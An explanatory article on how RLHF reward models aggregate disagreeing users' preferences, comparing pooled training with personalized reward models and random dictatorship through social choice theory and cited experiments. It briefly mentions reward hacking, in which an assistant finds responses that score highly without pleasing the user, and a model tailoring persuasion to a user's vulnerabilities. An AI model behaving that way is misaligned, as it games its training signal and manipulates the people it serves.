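# Personalized reward models and random dictatorship as ways to avoid aggregating users' preferences

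## Reward models and the problem of combining users' preferences

Personalized reward models and random dictatorship are two proposals for training an AI assistant on the judgements of people who disagree. Companies train assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude partly on human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and the developer uses their comparisons to build a reward model, a program that scores any response the assistant might give. The usual method merges everyone's comparisons into one reward model, which sets one standard of good behaviour for every user. This merging is a form of aggregation, which means turning several people's differing preferences into one choice. Economists have known since the 1950s that every general rule for aggregation has some unwelcome property. The two proposals are appealing because they seem to make aggregation unnecessary.

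### From comparisons to a trained assistant

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a language model that can already produce text. The developer shows people two responses to the same prompt and asks which they prefer. The developer then uses their answers to fit a reward model, usually a neural network, which takes in a prompt and a response and scores the response with a single number. Reinforcement learning, a kind of automated trial and error, then shifts the assistant towards responses with high scores. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues describe these steps in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024).

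Fitting the scores requires some assumption about how scores relate to choices. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / [exp(r(x, y)) + exp(r(x, y′))]

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are two responses to it, r(x, y) is the score of response y, and exp is the exponential function. The left-hand side is the probability that a person picks y over y′, which depends only on the difference between their scores. People pick each response half the time if the scores are equal, but they pick the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time if it leads by one point and about 95% if it leads by three. The fitting procedure adjusts r to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Because a network computes the scores, the developer can also score responses that nobody has compared.

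In the next stage, the developer trains the model to maximize its average score minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal solution. The trained assistant produces response y to prompt x with a probability proportional to the original model's probability multiplied by exp(β · r(x, y)), where β is a number the developer chooses. A larger β means harder optimization, so small differences in score lead to large differences in behaviour.

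### What happens when people disagree

The Bradley-Terry formula has no variable for the person making the choice. In pooled training, the developer fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons without recording who made them. Halpern and colleagues point out that this treats annotators (the people who supply the comparisons) as interchangeable, and their conflicts as noisy measurements of one shared truth.

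Disagreement between labelers is sometimes largely error. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early use of reward models trained on human comparisons, hired labelers agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons between summaries. The researchers agreed among themselves only about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, but about 95% of the time where they had discussed the comparisons, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from slips and misreadings. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers compared responses to a much wider range of requests and agreed about 73% of the time. An agreement rate alone doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from carelessness and how much from people wanting different things.

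Suppose a hundred users ask an assistant the same kind of question. Sixty always choose a direct answer and forty always choose one with caveats. The direct answer wins 60% of comparisons in the pooled data, so the fitted reward model scores it ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, points higher. A hundred users with identical tastes who each chose the direct answer 60% of the time would produce the same gap, so more data of this kind cannot distinguish the two populations.

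The second stage of training magnifies this modest lead. If the original model gave both answers equally often, the trained assistant gives the direct answer 60% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 5, and 98% at β = 10. At that point, the forty almost never get what they asked for. A split of 51 to 49 would lead to the same result at a higher β.

Fitting one reward model to pooled comparisons also ignores how strongly users hold their preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from well-off families. Those customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so pooled training makes the chatbot mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students lose information they badly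 need. The paper proves that no deterministic procedure using such anonymous comparisons can recover the ranking of responses by their average value to users in every case, however many comparisons it has. Under mild conditions, pooled training does recover that ranking if users' valuations vary around the average in the same way for every response.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured the effect of pooling on a public Anthropic dataset, whose annotators had been told to judge half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick an assistant into a harmful response. A reward model fitted to the helpfulness half scored the harmful response above the safe one on 52% of these prompts, and one fitted to the harmlessness half did so on 4%. The model fitted to both halves did so on 25%, a compromise that resulted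 from the mixture of data rather than from anyone's choice.

### The Borda count

With only two responses, the pooled winner is the majority's favourite, but with three or more it may not be. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled Bradley-Terry fitting ranks responses as a Borda count would. In a Borda count, each voter ranks all the options. With three options, a voter's first choice earns two points, the second earns one and the third earns none. The option with the most points wins. Equivalently, the rule ranks options by how often a randomly chosen voter prefers them to a randomly chosen rival.

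We can add a third response, consisting mostly of caveats, to the running example. The sixty rank it last. The forty still rank the response with moderate caveats first, followed by the new response and then the direct one.

| Response | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Borda total | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 120 | 0 | 120 | 60% | 0 |
| With caveats | 60 | 80 | 140 | 70% | 0.31 |
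| Mostly caveats | 0 | 40 | 40 | 20% | −1.24 |

The answer with caveats now comes first, although sixty users out of a hundred still prefer the direct one. (The last column sets the direct answer's score at zero, since only differences count.)

At the best fit, no change to any single score can make the data more probable. This happens exactly when each response's predicted average win rate equals its observed average win rate. A response's predicted rate rises with its score, so responses with higher observed rates get higher scores. Individual predictions can still be badly off. In the example, the fitted model predicts that 58% of users prefer the answer with moderate caveats to the direct one, when only 40% do, and that 82% prefer it to the one with heavy caveats, when everybody does. The two errors cancel, so the moderate answer's predicted average win rate is 70%, the same as its observed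 average. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality of predicted and observed averages to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

A Borda count also rewards misreporting. If the sixty falsely rank heavy caveats above moderate ones, the totals become 120 for the direct answer, 80 for moderate caveats and 100 for heavy ones, so the direct answer, their first choice, wins.

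The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a free choice of score for each response. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on the subject, warns that collecting more comparisons of, say, long responses also changes the implicit voting rule. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace split judgements on a pair with the majority's verdict before fitting. This yields the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. In the example, it puts the direct answer back on top, so a step that looks like data cleaning determines which group gets its preferred answer. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) design training objectives that approximate different voting rules, so that developers can choose a rule deliberately. *Open Problems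 in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) stresses that any objective of this kind amounts to a collective decision rule, whether or not the developer meant to choose one.

### Arrow's theorem and how far it reaches

Social choice theory studies aggregation rules, which in their standard form take everyone's ranking of some alternatives and return one ranking for the group. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that majority voting on each pair of alternatives can fail to produce such a ranking. If one person ranks three options ABC, another BCA and a third CAB, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the group's preferences form a cycle.

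The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any rule does better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his requirements in their modern form. The rule must accept any combination of individual rankings and always return a ranking without cycles. If everybody prefers A to B, the group must too. No one person's preferences may always prevail regardless of what the others prefer. The group's ranking of A against B may depend only on how individuals rank A against B. Arrow proved that with three or more alternatives, no rule meets all of these conditions. The Borda count fails the last one. In the running example, adding a third response reversed the group's ranking of direct answers and moderate caveats, even though nobody changed their mind about those two.

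Giving up one condition or another leaves many usable rules, which can produce different results. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three respectable voting methods each produce a different winner from the same ballots.

This applies less clearly to reward models than the shared vocabulary suggests. Dai and Fleisig (2024) describe the differences in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*. An election has a short, fixed list of candidates, and theorists usually assume that every voter ranks them all. An assistant has endlessly many possible responses, each annotator sees only a handful of them, and the annotators may not resemble the users. A reward model also has to score text that did not exist when the annotators gave their preferences. Users interact only with the assistant, which is trained later using the reward model.

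Some of these differences make the impossibility less severe. Arrow requires a rule that works for all possible preferences, but real ones may have more structure. The three responses in the example can be ordered from no caveats to many, and each group likes responses less the further they are from its favourite. With preferences like these, majority voting cannot produce a cycle, so Arrow's conflict need not arise, although the forty are still outvoted. Other differences make the problem worse. The Borda count respects unanimity, but Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a reward model which scores responses by a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one response below another that every annotator likes less. This can happen because all the scores depend on the same few weights, and the weights that fit best overall may reverse an order that all annotators agree on.

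### Two proposals for avoiding the merger

With personalized reward models, the developer fits scores r(x, y, u) instead of r(x, y), where u is the user or a group the user belongs to, and the assistant optimizes for the scores of whoever is asking. In the running example, sixty people get direct answers and forty get caveats, so nobody has to decide which is better for all hundred. However, one person supplies far too few comparisons to train a whole network. Halpern and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to build one model for everybody and learn only a few numbers about each user.

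Random dictatorship gives everyone the same assistant behaviour, chosen according to one person's preferences. The developer assigns each person a probability in advance, draws one person at random, and has the assistant do what that person most prefers. In the running example, equal probabilities give the direct answer a 60% chance and the answer with caveats a 40% chance. The heavily hedged response, which changed the Borda count's result, doesn't affect these chances because it is nobody's favourite. The rule comes from voting theory, where a theorem of Allan Gibbard's singles it out among lotteries that give nobody a reason to lie about their preferences. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, apply it to AI training. They show that, under certain assumptions, a developer can closely approximate the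 lottery with a single fixed model, using the randomness of the model's answers in place of the draw.

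## The argument that no combining is needed

A group that must eat dinner at one restaurant has to combine its members' preferences, but not if everyone can go wherever they like. Conitzer and colleagues use this comparison to suggest that a population with strong disagreements might do better with several AI systems than with one, though they warn that separate systems could divide people needlessly or come into conflict. The economist Milton Friedman made a similar point in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), where he likens a market to a vote on the colour of ties in which each person gets the colour they voted for, whatever the majority likes (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day…*, 2012).

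The argument for personalized reward models applies the same reasoning to AI assistants.

### Five premises and their objections

The argument rests on five premises, and each faces an objection.

1. A response affects only the user who receives it. But AI agents increasingly act on things that users share, such as calendars and budgets, and Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, found that teams with one agent per user produced worse group outcomes than a single agent serving everyone.
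2. The developer can learn that user's preferences from the available feedback. But most users supply too few comparisons for a model of their own, as Halpern and colleagues note.
3. Other users' feedback does not shape that user's model. But the parts of the model that all users share let common tastes influence the scores of people with rare ones.
4. The developer knows who the user is. But new and anonymous users bring no history, and the assistant has to behave in some way towards them too.
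5. The user's preferences are all that should count. But Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that accuracy, honesty and lawfulness should bind an assistant whatever its users prefer.

### Why separate outcomes avoid the impossibility theorems

If all five premises hold, the conclusion follows. The framework in Root and Ahn's *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms* (2020) makes this easy to see. Each person i receives an outcome aᵢ, and an allocation is the full list (a₁, …, aₙ). People rank outcomes and care only about their own. A constraint determines which allocations are possible. Voting is the special case in which every possible allocation gives everybody the same outcome. Ideal personalization is the opposite case, where every allocation is possible.

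With no constraint, the developer can give each person their favourite. This rule is unanimous, since nobody prefers any other allocation. It is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. A false report changes only the outcome of the person who makes it, and that person was already getting their favourite. The rule is also non-dictatorial, because no one person's ranking determines what the others get.

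No voting rule can do as well. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that a rule that picks one outcome for a whole group, when at least three outcomes can win, is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship. Lotteries help very little, because random dictatorship is the only strategyproof lottery under which every option is certain to win for some set of preferences. This is Gibbard's theorem on random dictatorship, as *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (2023) states it.

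Root and Ahn show how these results depend on everyone sharing an outcome. They prove that with two people, every strategyproof and efficient rule gives both people their favourites when these are compatible. When the favourites clash, the rule gives one person priority, and the other gets the best outcome still available. If either person has the same favourite in two clashes, the same person must have priority in both.

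Two users, Ana and Ben, have assistants that book a meeting room with slots at nine and ten. They clash if both want nine or both want ten. Each person's favourite differs between the two clashes, so Ana can have priority at nine and Ben at ten. If they must instead share one outcome out of A, B and C, they clash whenever their favourites differ. Whoever has priority when Ana wants A and Ben wants B must also have it when Ana wants A and Ben wants C, because Ana's favourite is unchanged. The same person must then have priority when Ana wants B and Ben wants C, because Ben's favourite is unchanged. The same reasoning links all six possible clashes, so one person always gets their way, which is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for two people.

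Arrow's theorem needs more care because it concerns rules that rank every alternative, and here the alternatives are whole allocations. People who care only about their own outcome are indifferent between many allocations, so Arrow's assumption that any ranking is possible fails, but the impossibility sometimes remains. *Characterization of the Private Alternatives Domains Admitting Arrow Social Welfare Functions* (1980) identifies which families of such preferences allow a non-dictatorial rule. *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains* (Le Breton and Weymark, 2002) surveys preferences that economists commonly study and reports that some version of Arrow's theorem typically survives.

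A developer who can give everyone their favourite doesn't need the rest of the ranking. The rest matters when the best allocation isn't possible, for example when a company can maintain only three versions of its assistant for users with ten kinds of taste and has to decide whose favourites to give up.

### How much knowing the user is worth

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give a simple example of what a developer loses by treating users alike. In it, 51% of users prefer one answer to a subjective question and 49% prefer another. Always giving the majority's answer fails 49% of users every time. Random dictatorship instead gives each answer as often as users prefer it, which fails the larger group 49% of the time and the smaller group 51% of the time. Average satisfaction is then 0.51² + 0.49², or about 50%, slightly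 below the 51% from always giving the majority's answer. An assistant that knows who is asking can give each user the answer they prefer.

Barreto and colleagues generalize this with a game. The player picks one of two responses, y or y′, and a randomly drawn user h judges it. Let z(h) be the probability that h prefers y. A player who has to pick before meeting the user succeeds with probability E[z(h)] by choosing y and 1 − E[z(h)] by choosing y′, where E is the average over users, so this player's best chance of success is the larger of the two. A player who meets the user first can choose whichever response that user is more likely to prefer, and succeeds with probability max(z(h), 1 − z(h)).

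For each user, this maximum is at least z(h) and also at least 1 − z(h). Averaging over users preserves both inequalities, so:

E[max(z(h), 1 − z(h))] ≥ max(E[z(h)], 1 − E[z(h)])

In the 51/49 example, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.51. The gain is smaller when users choose less consistently. If 51% of users choose y six times out of ten and the rest choose it four times out of ten, the left side is 0.6 and the right side is 0.502. There is no gain if every user favors the same response, even if some choose it much more often than others.

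The inequality also holds for each user separately. A player who knows z(h) serves h at least as well as one who doesn't, so personalization with perfect knowledge makes nobody worse off. A real developer has to estimate z(h) and can get it wrong. Barreto and colleagues add that when users all agree, a model that can tell them apart has no advantage and may need more training examples to reach the same accuracy.

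### The case against the average user

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that pooled training aims at an "average user" who may not exist. If people's tastes form clusters, the average can fall between them, where there are no users. The paper uses the same 60/40 split between direct answers and caveats as the running example, and points out that fewer users are fully satisfied as more preferences are considered. If a population splits 60/40 on formality, detail and directness, and the three tastes are independent, an assistant that follows the majority each time gives only 22% of users everything they want. The paper also argues that a few thousand annotators cannot represent billions of users, whose wishes change with their expertise and how hurried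 they are.

Gârbacea complains that pooled training fully satisfies no one and also that it serves the majority at the minority's expense, but these are different failures. Pooled training can produce a compromise that nobody likes when responses vary by degree, as they do in length, but when the choice is between two distinct answers, it produces the one the majority prefers. Personalization would help in both cases, but the majority would gain much from it only in the first.

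Gârbacea claims that personalization is a Pareto improvement, meaning that it makes some people better off and nobody worse off. As evidence that personalization works, Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% over non-personalized models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized text generation.

Gârbacea also answers six objections. One is that current assistants already satisfy most people. Gârbacea replies that satisfied users have never tried anything better, and that high average satisfaction can hide a badly served minority. Another is that models' basic abilities should be improved first. Gârbacea replies that even a capable model fails the reader if it pitches an explanation at the wrong level. On cost, Gârbacea points to small add-on modules that adapt one large model to many users. One existing system serves thousands of these modules from a single graphics processor. Critics also doubt that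 preferences are stable enough to learn. Gârbacea thinks that some, such as tastes in style, are fairly stable, and that a model should treat the rest as depending on context.

The other two objections concern danger. One is that detailed user profiles make manipulation easier. Gârbacea replies that imposing the majority's norms on everyone is manipulation too. This reply is weak because it doesn't show that the two are equally dangerous, and Gârbacea also warns that a model could tailor its persuasion to one person's vulnerabilities. The paper relies on safeguards and user control to keep this risk manageable.

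The other is that society needs shared standards it can audit. Gârbacea agrees, and proposes "bounded personalization", in which style adapts to the user but factual accuracy, safety and protection of third parties do not (the paper sorts behaviours into three categories this way). This is sensible, but it abandons the premises that responses affect only the user and that only the user's preferences count. Someone still has to set the bounds for everybody. Gârbacea's case therefore supports a great deal of personalization but doesn't show that combining preferences is unnecessary.

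### Does anybody lose?

Experiments support the Pareto claim only for some methods. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured how often reward models correctly predicted which of two responses a user would prefer, separately for users with common preferences and for those with rare ones. The datasets were Personal-LLM, whose users are simulated, and DSP, which contains several styles of preference. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

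| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| VPL | 50.3 | 86.7 | 30.9 | 77.2 |
| GPO | 34.0 | 88.8 | 33.7 | 78.2 |
| P-RLHF | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

VPL, which infers a hidden variable for each user, did worse than pooled training for both groups on both datasets. GPO, which learns to predict preferences from a few examples, made the Personal-LLM minority far worse off. P-RLHF, which learns a set of numbers for each user, comes close to what Gârbacea promises. It helped minorities a great deal, and the only loss was 0.4 points for the DSP majority. PAFO, which Zhao and colleagues propose, did even better. It trains specialist models for majority and minority groups, then trains a single model to imitate them. But every method predicted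 majority preferences more accurately than minority ones.

Training a model to better predict a user's taste can also weaken its other abilities. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared eight personalization methods and found declines of up to 20% on tests of safety and reasoning, which they call a "personalization tax". They used Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, so the declines may differ in size for current systems. They also found that personalization has little room to improve predictions on some data. In one set of human judgements on summaries, the majority's verdict already matched each of the five annotators 81–87% of the time.

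### Competition between providers

None of the five premises concerns the developer's motives. A drugmaker that offers doctors a diagnostic assistant might know exactly what each doctor wants and still prefer to recommend its own products. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, prove that competition can sometimes make up for bad motives, provided companies can personalize.

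In their game, several providers first commit to how their models will converse. Each user then picks a provider, talks to its model and takes an action, such as prescribing a drug. User i's payoff depends on their action aᵢ and a fact y about the world, such as the patient's illness. A provider's payoff depends on y and every user's action. In the personalized version, a provider can offer each user a different model, and users see only their own offers. In the anonymous version, each provider offers everyone the same public model.

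The theorem needs a condition called Weak Market Alignment, which has two parts:

- Provider j's payoff is a sum over users, Σᵢ λⱼᵢ Fⱼᵢ(aᵢ, y), plus a constant. Fⱼᵢ measures how much provider j likes user i's action.
- User i's payoff is a sum over providers, Σⱼ wⱼᵢ Fⱼᵢ(aᵢ, y), plus a constant.

The weights λ and w cannot be negative, and both equations may hold approximately. Some blend of what the providers want from a user must match what that user wants, but no single provider has to share the user's goals.

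Collina and colleagues prove that, under this condition, every user of personalized models does nearly as well in any Nash equilibrium as they would with a perfectly aligned model that has only the information all the providers share. In a Nash equilibrium, no provider can gain by changing its offers while the others keep theirs the same.

The proof is short if the condition holds exactly. Suppose Ana does worse than this benchmark. Any provider could offer Ana the ideal model, and Ana would switch to it. Nobody else would see the offer, so only Ana's action would change. In equilibrium no provider can gain from making the offer, so the switch cannot raise the score F that any relevant provider gives Ana's action. But Ana's payoff is a positively weighted blend of those scores, so it cannot rise either. This contradicts the assumption that Ana would do better with the ideal model.

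The argument fails for anonymous models. In a version of the paper's counterexample, one of twenty possible facts is true, and only the providers know which. Ana and Ben each earn 1 for acting on the right fact, 0.1 for doing nothing and 0 for acting on a wrong one. Guessing earns 0.05 on average, so without information Ana and Ben do nothing. Provider 1 earns 1/3 if Ana acts correctly and 2/3 if Ben does nothing. Provider 2 has the same payoffs with Ana and Ben swapped.

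With public models, anything a provider tells one user reaches the other too. If both providers stay silent, each earns 2/3, and a provider that revealed the fact would earn only 1/3. So silence is an equilibrium, and the users get 0.1 each. With personalized models, provider 1 gains by telling Ana alone, and provider 2 gains by telling Ben alone. Both users then earn 1, while each provider ends up with 1/3 instead of 2/3.

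Collina and colleagues also show that when models are personalized, a new user cannot weaken the guarantee for existing users. With a public model, a provider may start withholding information from everyone to keep it from the newcomer. Anonymous models can serve everyone well under the stronger condition that each provider's payoff is a blend of the users' payoffs, if providers can also reveal everything they know.

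Collina and colleagues tested whether real preferences fit these conditions using OpinionQA, a dataset of answers that American demographic groups and language models gave to the same survey questions. The groups stood in for users and the models for providers. A weighted blend of the models' answers matched each group's answers better than the best single model or a simple average did, and the match improved with more models. Some groups were harder to match, including people who described themselves as very conservative. Errors for the stronger condition were 30–40% larger.

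The test offers modest support because its language models weren't competing for anyone, and the researchers defined the providers' payoffs so that the first part of Weak Market Alignment held automatically. They also measured average errors, but the theorem's guarantee depends on the worst case.

The theorem also assumes that each user's payoff depends only on that user's own action and the state of the world, which is the premise that a response affects nobody else. Collina and colleagues mention voting for a candidate as one action that providers might want to influence. People care about an election mainly because other people's votes affect them, yet in this model Ana's payoff doesn't depend on how Ben votes. If Ana does care how he votes, competition that gives Ben a better assistant could leave her worse off. Preferences about other people's choices also give rise to a paradox that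 the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970, in which letting people decide their own private affairs conflicts with unanimity.

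## Reward models fitted to individuals and groups

Few users supply enough feedback to train a reward model of their own, so most designs have users share part of the model. Designs range from a separate network for each user to a single network with only a few numbers specific to each user. More sharing makes it possible to serve people who have supplied little feedback, but it limits how far one person's scores can differ from everyone else's.

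### Separate models and clusters

The simplest design trains an ordinary reward model separately for each user. The developer fits one network to Ana's comparisons and another to Ben's. Ben's tastes can then affect Ana's scores only through the pretrained network both models started from.

Fitting a reward model to each user works well with plenty of data. As a benchmark, Dong and colleagues used individual models trained on a full dataset of about 100,000 comparisons. Real users rarely provide nearly that many. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) used PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and 21 language models. Its training data averaged fewer than four comparisons per user. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that a model fitted to so little feedback may exaggerate a user's past judgements. Such a model is also more open to reward hacking, in which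 the assistant finds responses that score highly but don't please the user.

A developer can get more data per model by grouping users. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, gave an early analysis of this approach. They were partly concerned with cost, since a company may be able to maintain five versions of an assistant but not five million. Their method chooses K reward models r₁, …, r_K to maximize

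Σᵢ maxₖ Σⱼ log P(user i's j-th choice | rₖ)

The inner sum measures how well model k explains user i's choices, and each user joins the cluster whose model explains their choices best. Nobody has to define the clusters in advance by age, nationality or anything else. The algorithm alternates between assigning users to models and refitting the models.

In the running example, K = 1 is pooled training, and K = 2 separates the sixty who want direct answers from the forty who want caveats. If ten of the forty prefer heavy caveats to moderate ones, two clusters would still group them with the other thirty, because the ten disagree with the thirty about only one pair of responses and with the sixty about all three pairs. That cluster's model would favour moderate caveats, which thirty of its forty members prefer. A third cluster would give the ten what they want, but its model would have only ten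 people's comparisons to learn from.

Park and colleagues prove a bound that reflects this trade-off. It limits how much worse off users are, in total, than they would be with the best assistant for each of them. The bound includes variance, the error from fitting models to limited data, which grows with K. It also includes bias, the error from treating different people as if they were the same, which shrinks as K grows. The bias depends on how much each user's comparisons differ from those of their cluster.

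Even if every cluster were uniform, halving this bound would take about sixteen times as many comparisons per user, compared with about four times as many for the individual models that Park and colleagues also study. They attribute the difference mainly to their proof, which has to cover every possible assignment of users to clusters, so the difference may not reflect how clustering performs in practice.

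### Shared adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) modifies a large network by training relatively few new parameters. The developer freezes the network's original weights and adds a correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, B and W. For a layer with 4,096 × 4,096 weights, full retraining would change 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and W has eight rows, LoRA trains only 65,536.

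Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, give all users the same B and each user a separate W:

ΔΘᵢ = B Wᵢ

Here ΔΘᵢ is the change to the network for user i. B determines the directions in which any user's model can move, and Wᵢ determines how user i's model moves along them. Sharing B halves the number of values stored per user in the example above, but the larger benefit is that everyone's data helps to fit B.

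Liu and colleagues tested this on Reddit TL;DR, a dataset in which people compare summaries of Reddit posts. With Llama 3 8B as the base model, their method predicted 74.65% of choices correctly, compared with 73.25% for the best earlier method. With the older GPT-J 6B, the figures were 66.93% and 66.13%. These gains are small, as might be expected when annotators mostly agree. The theoretical guarantee they prove also includes an error term that depends on how diverse the users' preferences are.

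### A few weights per user

The design that shares the most gives every user the same set of reward features and a short list of personal weights:

r(x, y, u) = w₁(u) φ₁(x, y) + … + w_d(u) φ_d(x, y)

Each feature φₖ scores response y to prompt x on some quality, and wₖ(u) is how much user u cares about that quality. The same network computes the features for all users.

Suppose there are two features, directness and caution. A direct answer scores 2 on directness and 0 on caution, and an answer with caveats scores 0 and 2. If Ana's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, her rewards are 1.6 for the direct answer and 0.4 for the one with caveats, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that she picks the direct answer 77% of the time. If Ben's weights are 0.3 and 0.7, the formula predicts that he picks the direct answer 31% of the time.

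Training finds whichever d features best explain the choices in the data. These features need not have names like those above, and users never have to say why they prefer one response to another.

Recommendation systems have long used the same idea to predict which films a person will like from a few ratings. They arrange users' preferences in a table with a row for each user and a column for each film, then approximate it as the product of two much smaller tables, one for users and one for films. Bose and colleagues point out that a language model has far too many possible prompts and responses to give each one a column. They therefore replace the second table with a neural network that can compute features for any text.

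Sharing features across users can greatly reduce the number of weights. Suppose a pretrained network represents each response with 4,096 numbers, and a developer wants linear reward models for 1,000 users. Separate models need about 4.1 million weights in total. Models that share ten features need about 51,000, made up of 40,960 for the features and ten for each user.

Clustering is the special case of this design in which each user has a weight of one on a single feature and zero on the rest. Barreto and colleagues warn that with too many features, the design can turn back into a set of separate models. The developer has to choose the number of features, d, so that they describe tastes many people share.

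Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *P-GenRM* that personalized reward models tend to reduce preferences that vary with the situation to a small, fixed set of criteria. For example, someone may want brevity from an assistant at work but long explanations when learning a language. The design can represent this in principle, since a feature can depend on the prompt, but only if one of the shared features distinguishes between the same situations.

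### Training the features and adding a new user

Barreto and colleagues call their version a reward-feature model. Training needs the same comparisons as ordinary RLHF, plus a label, which can be anonymous, showing which comparisons came from the same rater. The developer adjusts the features and all the raters' weights together to make the observed choices as probable as possible.

When a new user arrives, the developer shows them some pairs of responses, asks which response in each pair they prefer, and fits only the user's d weights, keeping the features frozen. This is logistic regression on the differences φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′), which is easy because the fitting procedure cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. It needs so little computing power that it could run on the user's own device.

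LoRe, Bose and colleagues' method, follows the same two stages. In their experiments, they kept a pretrained reward model frozen and learned only a linear map from its internal description of a response to the shared features. They also averaged the training error within each user before summing across users, so a person with five comparisons counts as much towards the features as a person with five hundred.

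LoRe requires each user's weights to be non-negative and add up to one, so every user's reward is a weighted average of the shared features. This makes the weights easy to read as proportions, but it limits which tastes the model can represent. If Ana likes long answers and Ben dislikes them, LoRe needs one feature that rewards length and another that rewards brevity. And if every feature scores response y above y′, LoRe predicts that every possible user prefers y, no matter how many comparisons a new user with the opposite taste supplies.

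*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) drops the restriction, so some users can put negative weight on a feature that others value. Barreto and colleagues also allow negative weights. Both LoRe and the reward-feature model can still fail a new user who cares about something none of the features measures.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticizes methods like LoRe for estimating each user's weights without using patterns in other users' weights, and for producing a single best guess with no indication of how uncertain it is. As a result, the weights for someone who has made three comparisons look as definite as the weights for someone who has made three hundred.

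### Why the number of raters matters

Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between a model's error on n comparisons from each of m raters and its error across the whole population of users.

The bound depends on how much a model's error varies between comparisons made by the same rater and how much its average error varies between raters. Collecting more comparisons from each rater averages out the first kind of variation but does not reduce the second. With a fixed number of raters, the bound therefore never falls to zero, however many comparisons each gives. For example, asking ten people a thousand questions reveals little about how other people differ from them.

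Suppose the error ranges from 0 to 1, with a variance of 0.08 within raters and 0.02 between them. At 95% confidence, the formula gives a bound of 0.059 for 100 raters making ten comparisons each. Unlimited comparisons from the same 100 raters would lower the bound only to 0.053. Using 1,000 raters making one comparison each would lower it to 0.028, with the same total number of comparisons as in the first case.

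For a fixed budget, the bound is lowest when each comparison comes from a new rater. Barreto and colleagues present this as a guide rather than a rule, since recruiting so many people may be impractical. One comparison also provides very little information about a rater's own weights.

### Experiments with shared features

Barreto and colleagues tested their model with simulated users on UltraFeedback, a dataset with about 61,000 training examples. They defined 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length and its number of adverbs. Each simulated user either liked or disliked each property, giving 8,192 possible users. The reward-feature model had no access to these properties and had to learn its own features.

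After ten comparisons from each of 500 new users, a model with 32 features predicted their choices correctly about 70% of the time. Refitting only the last layer of an ordinary pooled reward model to each new user did no better than leaving the pooled model alone, which suggests that a model has to distinguish between raters during training to learn features on which they differ. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o performed at about chance when given the same ten comparisons in their prompts.

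The advantage also held when the models were used to choose responses. Each reward model selected one response from up to 40 candidates generated for each prompt. Simulated users preferred the reward-feature model's selections more often than the pooled model's, and the difference grew with the number of candidates.

These users suited the method because their preferences were perfectly consistent and were weighted sums of features, as the model assumes. In a harder test, existing reward models served as the users. The reward-feature model matched or beat pooled training in most cases, although the researchers had first removed examples on which two or fewer of these "users" disagreed with the majority. In another test with UltraFeedback, it scored 61.61%, practically the same as the 61.49% reported for variational preference learning (VPL).

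Bose and colleagues compared the accuracy of LoRe and pooled training for users absent from the training data. LoRe reached 93.3% on the most diverse version of PersonalLLM, while pooled training reached 86.4%. The corresponding figures were 66.2% and 60.0% on Reddit TL;DR, and 71.0% and 61.0% on PRISM.

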